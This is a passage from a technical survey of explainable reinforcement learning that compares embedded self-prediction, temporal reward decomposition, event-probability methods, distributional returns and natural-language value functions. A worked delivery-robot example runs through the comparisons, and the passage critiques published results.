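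Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, look further ahead and use only three features. They estimate Q-values for the actions of all 22 players, using records of 95 matches from the Japanese league. Each Q-value is a weighted sum of successor features for the attacking team:

- the value of a shot, with a weight of 1
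- the cost of losing the ball outside the attacking third of the pitch, with a weight of −0.5
- the time the ball spends in the attacking third, with a weight of 0.2

An analyst can change the weights to see how different tactical priorities would affect the ranking of actions. For example, raising the third weight from 0.2 to 1 changed the best movement for a player without the ball from backward-right to forward-right. As with the robot at the depot, the features still describe the old behaviour, which here is the play in the recorded matches. Ide and colleagues therefore present the result as a sensitivity analysis, not as a prediction of how a team with other priorities would play.

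The weight on a named feature can also be a misleading measure of its importance. The feature for time in the attacking third is counted every tenth of a second, without discounting, so one second there adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the Q-value. A shot adds at most 1, because its value is an estimated probability of scoring. A reader who compared only the weights would think shots mattered most.

An earlier type of model, which valued each player independently, ranked forward movement highest for players without the ball in 99.21% of situations. In the new model, no direction ranked highest in more than 17.63% of situations. This variety seems more plausible, but it does not show that the rankings are right, and the two models also differ in their rewards, architecture and training. Across 20 teams, the new model's average Q-values correlated only weakly (0.29) with the quality of the chances the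 teams created over a season.

### Making the agent use its own predictions

Successor features only work if the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. The embedded self-prediction (ESP) model of Lin, Lam and Fern removes this requirement. The designer chooses a list of features $F$ that people can understand, such as fuel use or a safe landing. One network learns a general value function (GVF) for each feature, which predicts its discounted future total. A second network, the combining function $C$, turns these predictions into a Q-value:

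$$Q(s,a)=C\big(Q_F(s,a)\big).$$

GVFs trained alongside an ordinary agent might describe its future accurately without affecting its decisions. In ESP, the Q-value depends on the state and action only through the GVFs. The GVFs predict what will happen if the agent follows the policy defined by its own Q-values, which is why they are called self-predictions.

Training follows DQN but has two targets. Let $a^+$ be the greedy next action according to an older copy of the networks, marked with a minus sign. The combining function learns from the reward and the GVFs learn from the features:

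$$y_C=r+\beta\,Q^-(s',a^+),\qquad y_F=F(s,a)+\gamma\,Q_F^-(s',a^+).$$

The first update changes only the combining function. This prevents rewards from training the GVFs to encode hidden information, as could happen in a concept bottleneck whose parts are all trained together. The discount factors β and γ can differ, so a designer could leave the GVFs undiscounted to make them easier to read, though the experiments used equal discount factors.

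Lin and colleagues prove convergence for a tabular version, in which a rule assigns each list of GVF values to an entry in the combining function's table. The main condition, called Bellman sufficiency, is that if two state-action pairs are assigned to the same entry after a Bellman update of their GVFs, their Q-values must also be equal after a Bellman update. Under this condition and the usual ones for Q-learning, the policy converges to the optimal one, and the GVFs come as close as desired to the correct values if the older copy stays fixed for long enough between updates. It is an open question whether convergence also holds when the copy changes after every step.

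The delivery robot shows what goes wrong without sufficient features. If its only feature is deliveries, the GVF at S is 0.81 for both actions. The combining function has to give them the same Q-value, so it cannot represent the preference for the road. Adding falls as a second feature fixes this, since the GVFs are then (0.81, 0) for the road and (0.81, 0.09) for the bridge. One combining function that gives all five of the robot's Q-values exactly is

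$$Q=19\times\text{deliveries}-11\times\text{falls}-10.$$

This function attributes the whole gap between road and bridge to the risk of a fall, because −11 × (0 − 0.09) = 0.99. Reward decomposition splits the same gap into +1.8 for damage and −0.81 for energy. Both explanations are sound, but the first leaves out energy because the designer did not include it as a feature. The combining function's weights for deliveries and falls therefore have to account for the energy used by the moves.

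### Integrated gradients

A combining network is usually non-linear, so its features do not have fixed weights. Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients to calculate the contributions. Let $X_a$ and $X_b$ be the GVFs of the preferred and the rejected action. The weight of feature $i$ is the average slope of $C$ in that feature along the straight line from $X_b$ to $X_a$:

$$\theta_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial C}{\partial X_i}\big(X_b+t\,(X_a-X_b)\big)\,dt.$$

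Each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference in that feature. The contributions add up to $C(X_a)-C(X_b)$, the difference between the Q-values, because the small changes in a function along a line add up to its total change.

Suppose a combining function multiplies the chance of delivery by the parcel's condition and by 10. One action has a chance of 1 and a condition of 0.8, so its value is 8. The other has a chance of 0.6 and a condition of 1, so its value is 6. Along the straight line between them, the average condition is 0.9, so the average slope for the chance is 9 and the chance contributes 9 × 0.4 = 3.6. The average chance is 0.8, so the average slope for the condition is 8 and the condition contributes 8 × (−0.2) = −1.6. The two contributions add up to 2, the difference between the actions' values.

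Lin and colleagues approximate the integral with 30 steps and shorten long explanations to minimal sufficient ones. The line can pass through combinations of features that no action would produce, where the network's slopes may be unreliable. The sum would still be right, but its division among the features could be misleading.

### Scores, accuracy and a flaw

Lin and colleagues tested ESP on Lunar Lander, cartpole and Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft II. In Tug of War, two players buy units for a top and a bottom lane, and each tries to destroy an enemy base. In the first two tasks, the ESP agents' final scores were statistically indistinguishable from DQN's over ten training runs. In Tug of War, an ESP agent with 17 features won nearly every game against its training opponent. A network of the same shape without the GVF training consistently failed to learn, probably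 because it had to compress everything relevant into 17 numbers with no training signal for what each number should represent.

To check the GVFs, the researchers ran each agent's policy from test states and compared the predictions with what happened. The errors were small by the end of training, though in cartpole they first rose sharply, because an agent that drops the pole at once has an easily predictable future. The agents had reached the test states themselves, so the checks don't show that the predictions would be accurate in unfamiliar situations.

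Lin and colleagues found such a problem by mirroring a state in cartpole. With the cart close to the right edge and moving right, the agent correctly pushed left, and the main reason in the explanation was the edge. They then reversed every number in the state, so that the cart was close to the left edge and moving left. The agent still pushed left, towards failure. This time the main reason in the explanation was keeping the pole upright, and the edge had too little weight. They concluded that the agent had probably seen few such states and needed more training on the left side of the track.

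The agent made a similar mistake in Tug of War when it faced a new opponent. It had enough money to defend its bottom base against a large attack but bought only one building there, and lost. The GVFs predicted that buying more would protect the base, but an optimistic prediction of the damage the agent could do later in the top lane outweighed this. The agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training. The Q-values alone would have shown that the agent preferred to save money, but not that this preference depended on the damage it predicted in the top lane.

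These cases show that ESP explanations can help find faults, but not how often they would. The explanations also depend on features that someone has to design. Lin and colleagues argue that this effort is worthwhile when explanations matter, and that many applications already have suitable variables. Their larger Tug of War model, with 131 features, covered more aspects of the game than the one with 17 but learned less steadily.

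Nath, Subbaraj and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels*, try to remove the need for manual design. Their method divides the screen into objects and learns a quantity to predict for each one, choosing quantities that help the agent earn rewards. The agents performed competitively in grid tasks and video games, including CoinRun. But, as with R-Mask's components, a person has to work out what each learned quantity means. The network also combines the GVFs with other information from the screen before it computes the Q-values, so the differences between the GVFs might not be enough to explain why the agent preferred one action to another.

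## Stating value as the time of rewards or the chance of success

Reward components, belief maps and GVFs are all discounted totals, so the delivery entry is the same for the slow road and the risky bridge. A method can distinguish delay from risk only if it keeps time steps separate or leaves out the discount.

### Rewards step by step

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), which replaces the single Q-value with a list. The list has one entry for the expected reward at each of the next $N$ steps and a last entry for all the reward after them. In the paper's example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 each, one after another, or up to a chest worth 4. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the chest. The lists are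 (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for the coins and (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for the chest, so a reader can see that the drone prefers the coins only because most of them come sooner.

For the delivery robot, with $N = 2$, the lists are:

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | −1 | −0.9 | +7.29 | 5.39 |
| Bridge | −1 | +5.4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Road minus bridge | 0 | −6.3 | +7.29 | +0.99 |

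This explanation is sound, and it shows that the bridge's expected reward comes sooner while the road's is larger. But the bridge's +5.4 is 0.9 × 6, and the 6 is an average over a delivery and a fall, so TRD shows when the reward is expected but not the risk of falling.

A TRD network has $N+1$ outputs for each action, $x_0$ to $x_N$. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the method finds the next action $a^+$ whose outputs have the highest sum, and sets the targets

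$$y_0=r,\qquad y_i=\gamma\,x_{i-1}(s',a^+)\ \text{ for } 1\le i<N,\qquad y_N=\gamma\big[x_{N-1}(s',a^+)+x_N(s',a^+)\big].$$

The next state's list shifts one place later, because a reward two moves away from $s'$ is three moves away from $s$. The last two entries merge to keep the list the same length. The targets add up to the ordinary Q-learning target, but training corrects each entry separately. When Towers and colleagues trained on the total alone, the entries did not converge to their correct values, which makes sense because many different lists have the same total.

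The same update works in a table. After the robot's first two deliveries by road, the list for the road would be (−0.75, −0.225, 0), which adds up to the same −0.975 as before. An engineer could see from the 0 at the end that the estimate does not yet include the delivery.

For long tasks, each entry can cover several steps. Six entries of five steps each reach as far ahead as 30 single-step entries, but they don't show when rewards are expected within each group.

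Towers and colleagues took existing DQN agents for three Atari games and trained a TRD network to replace each one. The new network learned first from the old agent's stored moves and then from four million steps of its own play, with a penalty for departing from the old agent's choices. With 25 entries, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout (the old agent scored 386.9), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (2,433). Training processed about 10% fewer steps per second than ordinary DQN training, partly because the old network also had to run.

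The drawback is therefore small, but the lists describe the new agents and may not describe the old ones. Although the new agents' Q-values were close to the old agents', value ambiguity means that two networks can output the same total even when the expected rewards that add up to it arrive at different times.

In one Space Invaders frame, the list had clear peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead. A third expected reward was spread over steps 23 and 24, and a fourth over steps 30 to 40. After removing the discount, Towers and colleagues interpret each entry as the agent's confidence that it will receive a reward at that step. This interpretation works only if every reward is either 0 or one fixed amount, as in these games after clipping, so it does not apply to the average of 6 in the bridge example.

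Even with such rewards, the entries do not show which rewards occur together. Entries of 0.5 at steps 23 and 24 could mean that exactly one hit is certain and is equally likely at either step, or that there is an even chance of hitting at both steps or at neither.

The lists are most useful for comparing actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, the difference between the lists for firing and waiting had one spike in each direction and then disappeared, because firing brought a reward immediately and waiting brought the same reward slightly later. The two Q-values would have differed only slightly.

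TRD also allows a separate saliency map for each step. In Breakout, the ball mattered most for the next step's reward and the bricks for the reward 40 steps ahead, as a player would expect. In one late-game frame, however, the ball mattered for the distant reward but not the near one, and Towers and colleagues could not explain why.

*TalkToAgent* avoids the retraining by simulating the most probable future and splitting its rewards by time and type. This requires a simulator, and it would miss the fall from the bridge, as would the earlier method that inspired it.

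### Events step by step

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* can show the risk as well. Its method, TPD, can predict the probability of a chosen event, such as a delivery or a fall, on each future move. It learns these probabilities through fixed-horizon values. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that the event should happen within the next $h$ moves. After each move, every horizon $h$ gets the update

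$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_h(s,a)+\alpha\big[e+\gamma\,Q_{h-1}(s',a')\big],$$

where $e$ is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 otherwise, $a'$ is the action that the policy would take in $s'$, and $Q_0$ is always 0. Subtracting neighbouring horizons then gives the probability of the event on move $h$:

$$p_h(s,a)=\frac{Q_h(s,a)-Q_{h-1}(s,a)}{\gamma^{\,h-1}}.$$

For falls from the bridge, with γ = 1, $Q_1$ is 0 and $Q_2$ is 0.1, so the probability of a fall on the second move is 0.1. The full set for the robot is:

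| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, delivery | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bridge, delivery | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bridge, fall | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

This table makes it clear that the road is slower and the bridge is riskier. The Q-values can still be calculated by multiplying each event's probability by its reward and the discount for its move, adding the results, and subtracting the cost of the moves. For the bridge, this gives 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20) − 1.9 = 4.4.

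When stored in a table, these estimates converge for any discount factor, under the usual conditions on visits and learning rates. The proof is simple because no estimate depends on itself. $Q_1$ depends only on observed events, $Q_2$ only on events and $Q_1$, and so on.

The paper argues that learning the probabilities directly would require data from the policy itself, which rarely tries the alternatives that a contrastive explanation needs. But TRD's update suggests that they could also be learned from exploratory data. The probability of a fall $h$ moves after $s$ is the average probability of a fall $h-1$ moves after the next state $s'$, so the predictions could be shifted by one place, as TRD does with rewards.

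The researchers tested TPD on a taxi with limited fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and on each move the taxi has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic. With 10 units left, the predictions showed a pick-up after four or five steps and a drop-off after nine or ten. With 9 units, they showed a stop at the petrol station first and a pick-up from about step 18. A reader can infer that the agent has learned to refuel first when it has 9 units but not when it has 10. The predictions for 10 units also showed a possible failure at step 10, because traffic could delay the taxi too often. The researchers suggest that a designer who doesn't want the agent to take this risk could raise the penalty for running out of fuel.

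Because this task was small, they could calculate the true probabilities and compare their estimates against them. The mean squared errors were tiny, at most 0.0006 for any event, and they call the explanations reliable and trustworthy. The largest single errors were much worse, ranging from 0.12 to 0.28 for the actions the agent chose and from 0.21 to 0.78 for the actions it rejected. Averaging over 30 steps can easily hide such errors, because most steps have almost no chance of a given event. The errors are also largest for rejected actions, where contrastive explanations need accuracy to answer questions such as "why not east?"

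Learning the predictions took five million training steps, compared with half a million for the agent. TPD's 30-step horizon also cuts off everything later, whereas TRD keeps the remainder in its last entry. All the results use a table instead of a neural network, so it remains to be seen how well TPD works with networks.

### Three estimates of the chance of success

A bystander may not want to read 30 probabilities per event. Cruz and colleagues reduce the explanation to one number, the probability that the robot will complete its task if it takes the action. They compare three ways to obtain it.

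The first is for the robot to count how often it has taken each action in each state and how many of those runs ended in success, then divide the successes by the total. This requires it to remember the path of every run.

The second is to learn the probability in a table of its own, alongside the Q-values:

$$\mathbb{P}(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}(s,a)+\alpha\big[\varphi+\mathbb{P}(s',a')\big].$$

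The flag φ is 1 when the task is completed and 0 otherwise. There is no discount, so a late success counts as much as an early one. With enough experience and a decreasing learning rate, the delivery robot would learn a value of 1 for the road and 0.9 for the bridge. Each value is the sum of TPD's delivery probabilities over all moves.

The third method needs no extra memory because it converts the Q-value itself:

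$$\hat P=(1-\sigma)\Big(\tfrac12\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R}+1\Big).$$

$R$ is the reward for success and σ is the probability that a move goes astray. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1.

Cruz and colleagues tested all three on a simulated robot that had to reach a table in the last of six rooms. Two equally long routes lead there, and each of the four rooms in between has an exit that ends the run in failure. The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the table and -1 for leaving by an exit. In one version every move succeeds, and in the other, 10% go astray. They trained 20 robots for 300 runs each and measured how far the other two estimates were from the counts for the three actions in the first room. As a control, they added 20% random noise to the counts.

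| Mean squared error against the counts | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable moves, learned | 0.0117 | 0.0110 | 0.0178 |
| Reliable moves, converted | 0.0095 | 0.0065 | 0.0083 |
| Reliable moves, noisy counts | 0.0187 | 0.0245 | 0.0226 |
| Unreliable moves, learned | 0.0153 | 0.0171 | 0.0161 |
| Unreliable moves, converted | 0.0058 | 0.0068 | 0.0045 |
| Unreliable moves, noisy counts | 0.0271 | 0.0166 | 0.0218 |

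An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points. The converted values were always closest to the counts. In one case, the learned values were slightly worse than the noisy control.

However, the counts are a poor standard because they include every failure since the start of training. Suppose an action led to success in 20 of its first 100 tries and, once the robot had improved, in 90 of the next 100. The count would give 55%, although the current chance of success is 90%. An estimate that differs more from the count may therefore be more accurate.

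The estimates differed more in the second room, where moving left leads to an exit. With unreliable moves, the counts gave this action a 4.76% chance of success, the learned table 14.60% and the conversion 22.67%. A left move goes through the exit 90% of the time, so the true chance of success is at most 10%, and only the estimate from the counts is within that limit.

### Testing the conversion

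The formula comes from a simple case. If the only reward is $R$ at the end, and success is certain after a delay of $n$ steps, then $Q=R\gamma^n$. Solving for $n$ gives the distance to the goal, which Cruz and colleagues rescale to resemble the curves of the other two methods. They chose the base-10 logarithm, the factor of ½ and the added 1 to match those curves, so the derivation does not make the result a probability.

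The formula underestimates the chance of a certain success that is delayed. With γ = 0.9 and σ = 0, each step of delay lowers the result by about 2.3 percentage points, so a certain success 20 steps away comes out as 54%, and one 44 steps away as 0. The formula can also overestimate the chance of an immediate reward. If an action immediately yields $R$ with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, its Q-value is $0.1R$, and the formula turns this 10% chance into 50%.

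For the delivery robot, with $R = 10$, the results are:

| | Q-value | Converted | True chance of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5.39 | 87% | 100% |
| Bridge | 4.4 | 82% | 90% |

The logarithm preserves the order of the Q-values, which is correct here because the road has both the higher Q-value and the better chance of delivery. The order can be wrong in other cases, since a certain success 44 steps away gets an estimated chance of 0 and an immediate 10% chance gets 50%. Even with the right order, the robot's owner would believe that one trip in eight by road fails. Setting σ to 0.1 to allow for falls would not help, because it applies to both routes and lowers their estimates to 78% and 74%.

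Shaping can also stop the method from producing any answer. With a potential of 6 at S, the Q-values are −0.61 and −1.6, which have no real logarithms, even though the robot delivers every parcel.

Some of the published numbers do not fit the formula either. In a small demonstration with a real robot, Cruz and colleagues report a Q-value of 0.744 and a 95.8% chance of reaching the table. With $R = 1$ and σ = 0, the formula gives 93.6%, and 95.8% would require a Q-value of about 0.82. For the left move in the second room, the formula converts the average Q-value of 0.1202 to 48.6%, but the published figure is 22.67%. Averaging may explain this larger difference, because converting each robot's Q-value and then taking the mean gives a lower result than converting the mean, especially if some of the values are negative and count as 0.

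In another task, a robot arm sorted six objects using only camera images. Cruz and colleagues report a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object first and 38% for moving left. They had neither counts nor a learned table to check these figures against. The arm earns 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, so there is no single final reward to use as $R$. A Q-value of 0.45 gives the reported 59% if $R$ is the total reward of 3, but 83% if $R$ is the reward of 1 for the last object.

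Also, the network's last layer was a softmax, which forces the values of the four actions to add up to 1. Such values cannot correctly predict returns that can reach 3, no matter what formula is applied to them afterwards.

### Negative values and tasks without an end

In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task*, Ayala, Cruz and colleagues (2021) adapted the conversion to tasks with no final reward. They set $R$ to the highest reward the agent can earn in a single step and tested this on Space Invaders. At the start of the game, average Q-values between 6.85 and 7.15 became "probabilities" between 67.8% and 68.8%. Ayala and colleagues acknowledge that these are too close together to explain why the agent preferred one action.

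It is also unclear what has a 68% chance of happening. All nine trained agents destroyed the swarm of alien ships. The reported figures fit $R = 30$, the reward for a ship in the top row. But the reward for a bonus ship is 200, and with $R = 200$ the same Q-values would give about 27%. In other tasks, the Q-value can exceed any individual reward. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a Q-value of 10 when γ = 0.9, and the formula would give 100% for any action with a Q-value of at least 1.

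Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, dealt with negative values by rescaling the Q-values in each state before converting them:

$$Q_{\text{norm}}(s,a)=\frac{(Q(s,a)-Q_{\min})(R-b)}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}.$$

$Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values observed in that state, and $b$ is a small constant. They tested this on a simulated drone that looks for a mailbox in a square field, once with a single mailbox per run and once with a new mailbox after each find. Near the bottom-right corner in the first task, the method gave moving left a 97% chance of success and moving right an 88% chance. This order is sensible because the mailbox is more likely to be on the left.

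The rescaling removes what little information the Q-value gave about the real chance of success. The highest value in a state always becomes almost $R$, which converts to almost 100%. Schroeter and colleagues concede that an agent that has failed to learn the task could still report high probabilities. The formula as printed also turns the lowest value into 0, which has no logarithm, so that action gets no probability. If −0.61 and −1.6 were the highest and lowest values observed at S, the shaped delivery robot would report nearly 100% for the road and no probability for the bridge, even though the bridge succeeds nine times out of ten.

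The learned table has none of these problems, because it predicts success directly and does not depend on the rewards. However, it requires a second table, or a second network in a large task. A single chance of success also omits details that the owner may care about. For example, a 90% chance of success does not show whether the robot is more likely to fail by losing the parcel or by falling off the bridge.

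### The whole distribution of returns

Instead of choosing one event to predict, an agent can learn how likely every possible return is. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this distribution is of fundamental importance in its own right, and not just a tool for avoiding risk. If $Z(s,a)$ is the random return, whose average is the Q-value, then it satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

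$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}R(s,a)+\gamma\,Z(s',a^+),\qquad a^+=\arg\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}\,Z(s',a').$$

The $D$ means the two sides have the same distribution. For the bridge, the distribution has probability 0.9 at 7.1 and 0.1 at −19.9. For the road, it has probability 1 at 5.39.

Their algorithm, C51, represents each distribution by the probabilities of a fixed row of evenly spaced returns. *Plasticine* (2025) sets out the steps of an update:

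1. Take the predicted distribution for the best next action, multiply each return in the row by γ and add the observed reward.
2. These new returns usually fall between the fixed points, so divide the probability of each one between its two neighbours, with more for the nearer point.
3. Train the network to reduce the KL divergence between this target and its present prediction.

The second step slightly distorts the distribution of returns. If the fixed points lie at 5 and 10, a guaranteed return of 7.1 becomes a 58% chance of 5 and a 42% chance of 10. The average is still 7.1, but the graph shows two kinds of trip that never happen.

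C51 achieved the best results of its time on Atari games, but it was less clear why. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that theoretical support was scarce and mentions that predicting a whole distribution may give the network more to learn from. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) points to a gap between C51 and the theory in the paper that introduced it. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues later proved convergence for algorithms of this kind that learn from samples, in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

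The distribution of returns helps with explanation because a person can ask about more than the average. *Distributional RL* (Poupart, 2021) lists several measures of risk that can be calculated from the distribution, including the variance, the chance of a return below some threshold, and the value at risk, which is the return at a chosen percentile. The bridge has a variance of 65.6 and a 10% chance of a return below 0, while both figures are 0 for the road. The choice of percentile can change which route looks better. The bridge's return is worse than the road's at the 5th percentile, where it is −19.9, but better at the 20th, where it is 7.1.

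The spread comes from chance in the task and in the agent's own behaviour. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that random exploration adds randomness. The spread does not measure how well the agent knows the task, and a narrow distribution may only mean that the agent has not yet had an accident. For example, the robot has a 35% chance of crossing the bridge ten times without falling, and its records would then support a single spike at 7.1.

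Bellemare and colleagues also found that distributions can be unstable while the agent is still improving its policy, even when the averages are stable. Ties can cause this. When the penalty for a fall is only 9 and the two routes tie, the Q-value of moving on from the depot is the same whichever route comes next. But the distribution for that move would switch between one certain return and two possible ones each time the agent changed its choice of route.

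The distribution also doesn't identify the event behind each return. From a 10% chance of −19.9, the owner can learn that something bad may happen on the bridge, but the figures would be the same if the danger were a thief who takes the parcel, with a penalty of 20 for its loss. Nor does the distribution show when the loss happens, since each return is already a discounted total. Towers and colleagues suggest learning a separate distribution for each future step, which would show that the loss comes on the second move. To learn that the loss is a fall, the owner would still need a prediction that somebody had defined as "fall" in advance, as in TPD.

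## Value functions written in natural language

A written evaluation could mention a fall from the bridge even if no one had defined "fall" as something to predict. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) proposed such a value function in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, with a large language model explaining in words how good a state or action is. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in a longer paper with the same title and tested it on several games.

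### The language Bellman equation

The numerical Bellman equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, and averages over what might happen. The language version keeps this structure but gives each operation to a language model:

$$V^L(s_t)\approx G_1\Big(\big\{G_2\big(d(s_t,a_t^n,r_t^n,s_{t+1}^n),\;V^L(s_{t+1}^n)\big)\big\}_{n=1}^{K}\Big).$$

Here $V^L(s)$ is the written evaluation of state $s$, and $K$ is the number of sampled futures.

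- $d$ describes one transition in words: the action, the reward and the state that followed.
- $G_2$ joins this description to the evaluation of the next state, in place of addition.
- $G_1$ merges the $K$ joined texts into one, in place of averaging.

For the delivery robot at B, some sampled futures would read "the robot delivered the parcel" and others "the robot fell". $G_1$ might merge them into "the bridge usually ends in a delivery but sometimes in a serious fall". One step earlier, at S, $G_2$ would join this text to "the robot moved onto the bridge". The evaluation of the bridge would include the possible fall, which the Q-value of 4.4 does not show.

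The equation has no discount factor. Feng and colleagues suggest that merging can play the role of one if it keeps recent and relevant details and drops distant ones.

### One update, from rollouts to training data

The longer paper trains a written value function for Breakthrough, a board game played with pawns on a 5-by-5 board. A pawn moves one square forward, straight or diagonally, but captures only diagonally. The first player to reach the far row wins. One update works as follows:

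1. A strong search program plays four moves ahead from a position, several times over, and the method keeps the distinct continuations.
2. A small language model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) writes an evaluation of the position at the end of each continuation.
3. A larger model (70 billion parameters) reads the current position, a description of the moves in each continuation and the small model's evaluations. It writes a new evaluation of the current position, which does the work of $G_2$ and $G_1$ together.
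4. The position and the new text become a training example, and the small model learns to reproduce the text.
5. The process repeats from step 2 with the retrained small model.

This is bootstrapping, because the training target depends on the small model's own evaluations of later positions.

Feng and colleagues print one such update in full, and it contains a mistake. White has a pawn on d3, blocked by a black pawn on d4. In one of the two continuations, the black pawn leaves d4, and the small model's evaluation of that later position includes advice to move the white pawn from d3 to d4. The larger model copies this advice into its evaluation of the current position, where the move is illegal. This mistake could not occur with numerical addition, which carries back only a value from the later state.

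### What the experiments measured

In their first and simplest test, Feng, Wan and colleagues used a 4-by-4 grid with goals in two opposite corners. For a square three moves from both goals, the first update ruled out the two moves that would hit a wall. By the third update, information about the goals had reached the square, and the evaluation identified both best moves. In the same way, the delivery reward spread back one state per trip as the robot learned its Q-values.

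The longer paper starts with two mazes and no training at all. GPT-4o mini wrote an evaluation of each possible move, and then chose a move after reading them. In some versions it also received simulated futures, which came from random moves. These are the average rewards over 30 starting positions (closer to zero is better):

| Method | Double T maze | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses directly | −27.29 | −27.05 |
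| Model evaluates each move, no simulation | −18.33 | −33.57 |
| 4 futures, 1 step ahead | −17.48 | −12.65 |
| 4 futures, 3 steps ahead | −12.74 | −15.09 |
| 8 futures, 3 steps ahead | −11.19 | −12.23 |

Written evaluations helped in both mazes only when they drew on simulated futures. The comparison does not include numerical values calculated from the same simulations, so the improvement may come from looking ahead rather than from putting the result into words.

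In Breakthrough, the trained 8-billion-parameter model correctly identified the side with the advantage in more than 85% of test positions, compared with 61% for the best untrained model in a group that included GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. This is a large gain, but the figures measure only the verdict at the end of each evaluation. An evaluation with the right verdict counted as correct even if every reason in it was wrong, and evaluations without a readable verdict did not count.

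For noughts and crosses, Feng and colleagues trained a written value function and a policy together. They report that the win rate against a random opponent rose from 0.4 to 0.9, higher than that of GPT-4o or the same small model trained with PPO. The value function gave unfounded evaluations of moves missing from its training data, so the researchers used it only on moves that the policy was likely to make. Its evaluations of positions from a few rounds earlier also got worse as training continued, so they mixed the last three rounds of training data. With almost the same settings, the method learned faster and more steadily than an earlier reinforcement learning method on FrozenLake, a grid game where the player has to avoid holes in the ice.

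### What survives of the original equation

The language equation no longer uses arithmetic, but each evaluation still depends on the next one, and information about the outcome still travels backwards. Feng, Wan and colleagues say their equations are analogies rather than strict derivations, and the longer paper still lists a theoretical foundation as future work.

Averaging weights each outcome by how often it occurs, but merging has no such rule. The Breakthrough method discards the frequencies when it removes duplicate continuations. Out of ten trips from B, about nine end in a delivery and one in a fall. Removing duplicates leaves one delivery and one fall. Their numerical average is (9 − 21) / 2 = −6, although B is worth 6. A language model that reads the two descriptions cannot tell that falls are rare.

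Keeping the duplicates does not fully solve the problem. In noughts and crosses, each evaluation summarised five games. If each evaluation of the bridge summarised five trips, 59% of the batches would include no fall. Numerical averages from many such batches would still converge to the right value, because the batches with falls would offset those without. But a language model that learned to imitate the summaries perfectly would leave the fall out of more than half of its evaluations.

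For a fixed policy, applying the numerical equation once to every state shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Natural language reinforcement learning defines no measure of distance between texts, so a mistake like the illegal pawn move could spread from one evaluation to the next without shrinking.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, come closer to a guarantee. Their critic, the part of the agent that evaluates actions, learns to predict a short written summary of what will happen after an action. Its training target combines the next state the agent actually reached with the critic's own summary of what comes after that state. A second prompt turns the predicted summaries into a critique of the action. Hong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, some order-preserving rule converts each critique into the true Q-value.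 The critiques would then rank the road above the bridge, but the theorem does not provide the rule needed to recover the gap of 0.99. They also concede that the assumptions are hard to ensure in practice. One assumption concerns how well the written summaries combine, which is where the Breakthrough example went wrong.

### Checking written critics against returns

A critique has no correct wording to compare it with, so Hong and colleagues asked a separate language model to convert each one into a probability of success. They then measured how much of the variation in actual returns these probabilities explained, where 1 would be perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The tasks came from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer service requests. The critics had trained only on the retail cases:

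| Critic | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Written, trained | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Written, untrained | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Training made the written critic much more informative, but the numerical critic still predicted returns better. Hong and colleagues point out that the numerical critic was trained only to predict returns, whereas a critique is meant to help the agent improve. The critiques did seem to help their agent, which scored 0.42 on the retail tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.31 for PPO. With a 32-billion-parameter model the lead was smaller, 0.56 to 0.52, and on mathematics problems PPO was slightly ahead.

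In these experiments the critic predicted only one future per action, so most critiques of the bridge would leave out the fall, as would most of SPOT's trees. Hong and colleagues note that tasks with more randomness may need more predicted futures per action.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic for language models that solve mathematics problems. The critic reads a partial solution, reasons in writing about the difficulty and any errors so far, and uses that reasoning to score the chance of success from 0 to 10. Training then fits the scores to actual results.

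They argue that an ordinary critic, which outputs its estimate in a single pass through the network, cannot do enough computation for some value functions, and that reasoning in writing provides the extra computation. Their theory shows that such value functions exist, but not that mathematics problems have them. Their experiments give the argument some support. The error of single-pass critics hardly changed between models of 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and it varied sharply between training runs. Critics that reasoned in writing improved more with model size and varied less between runs.

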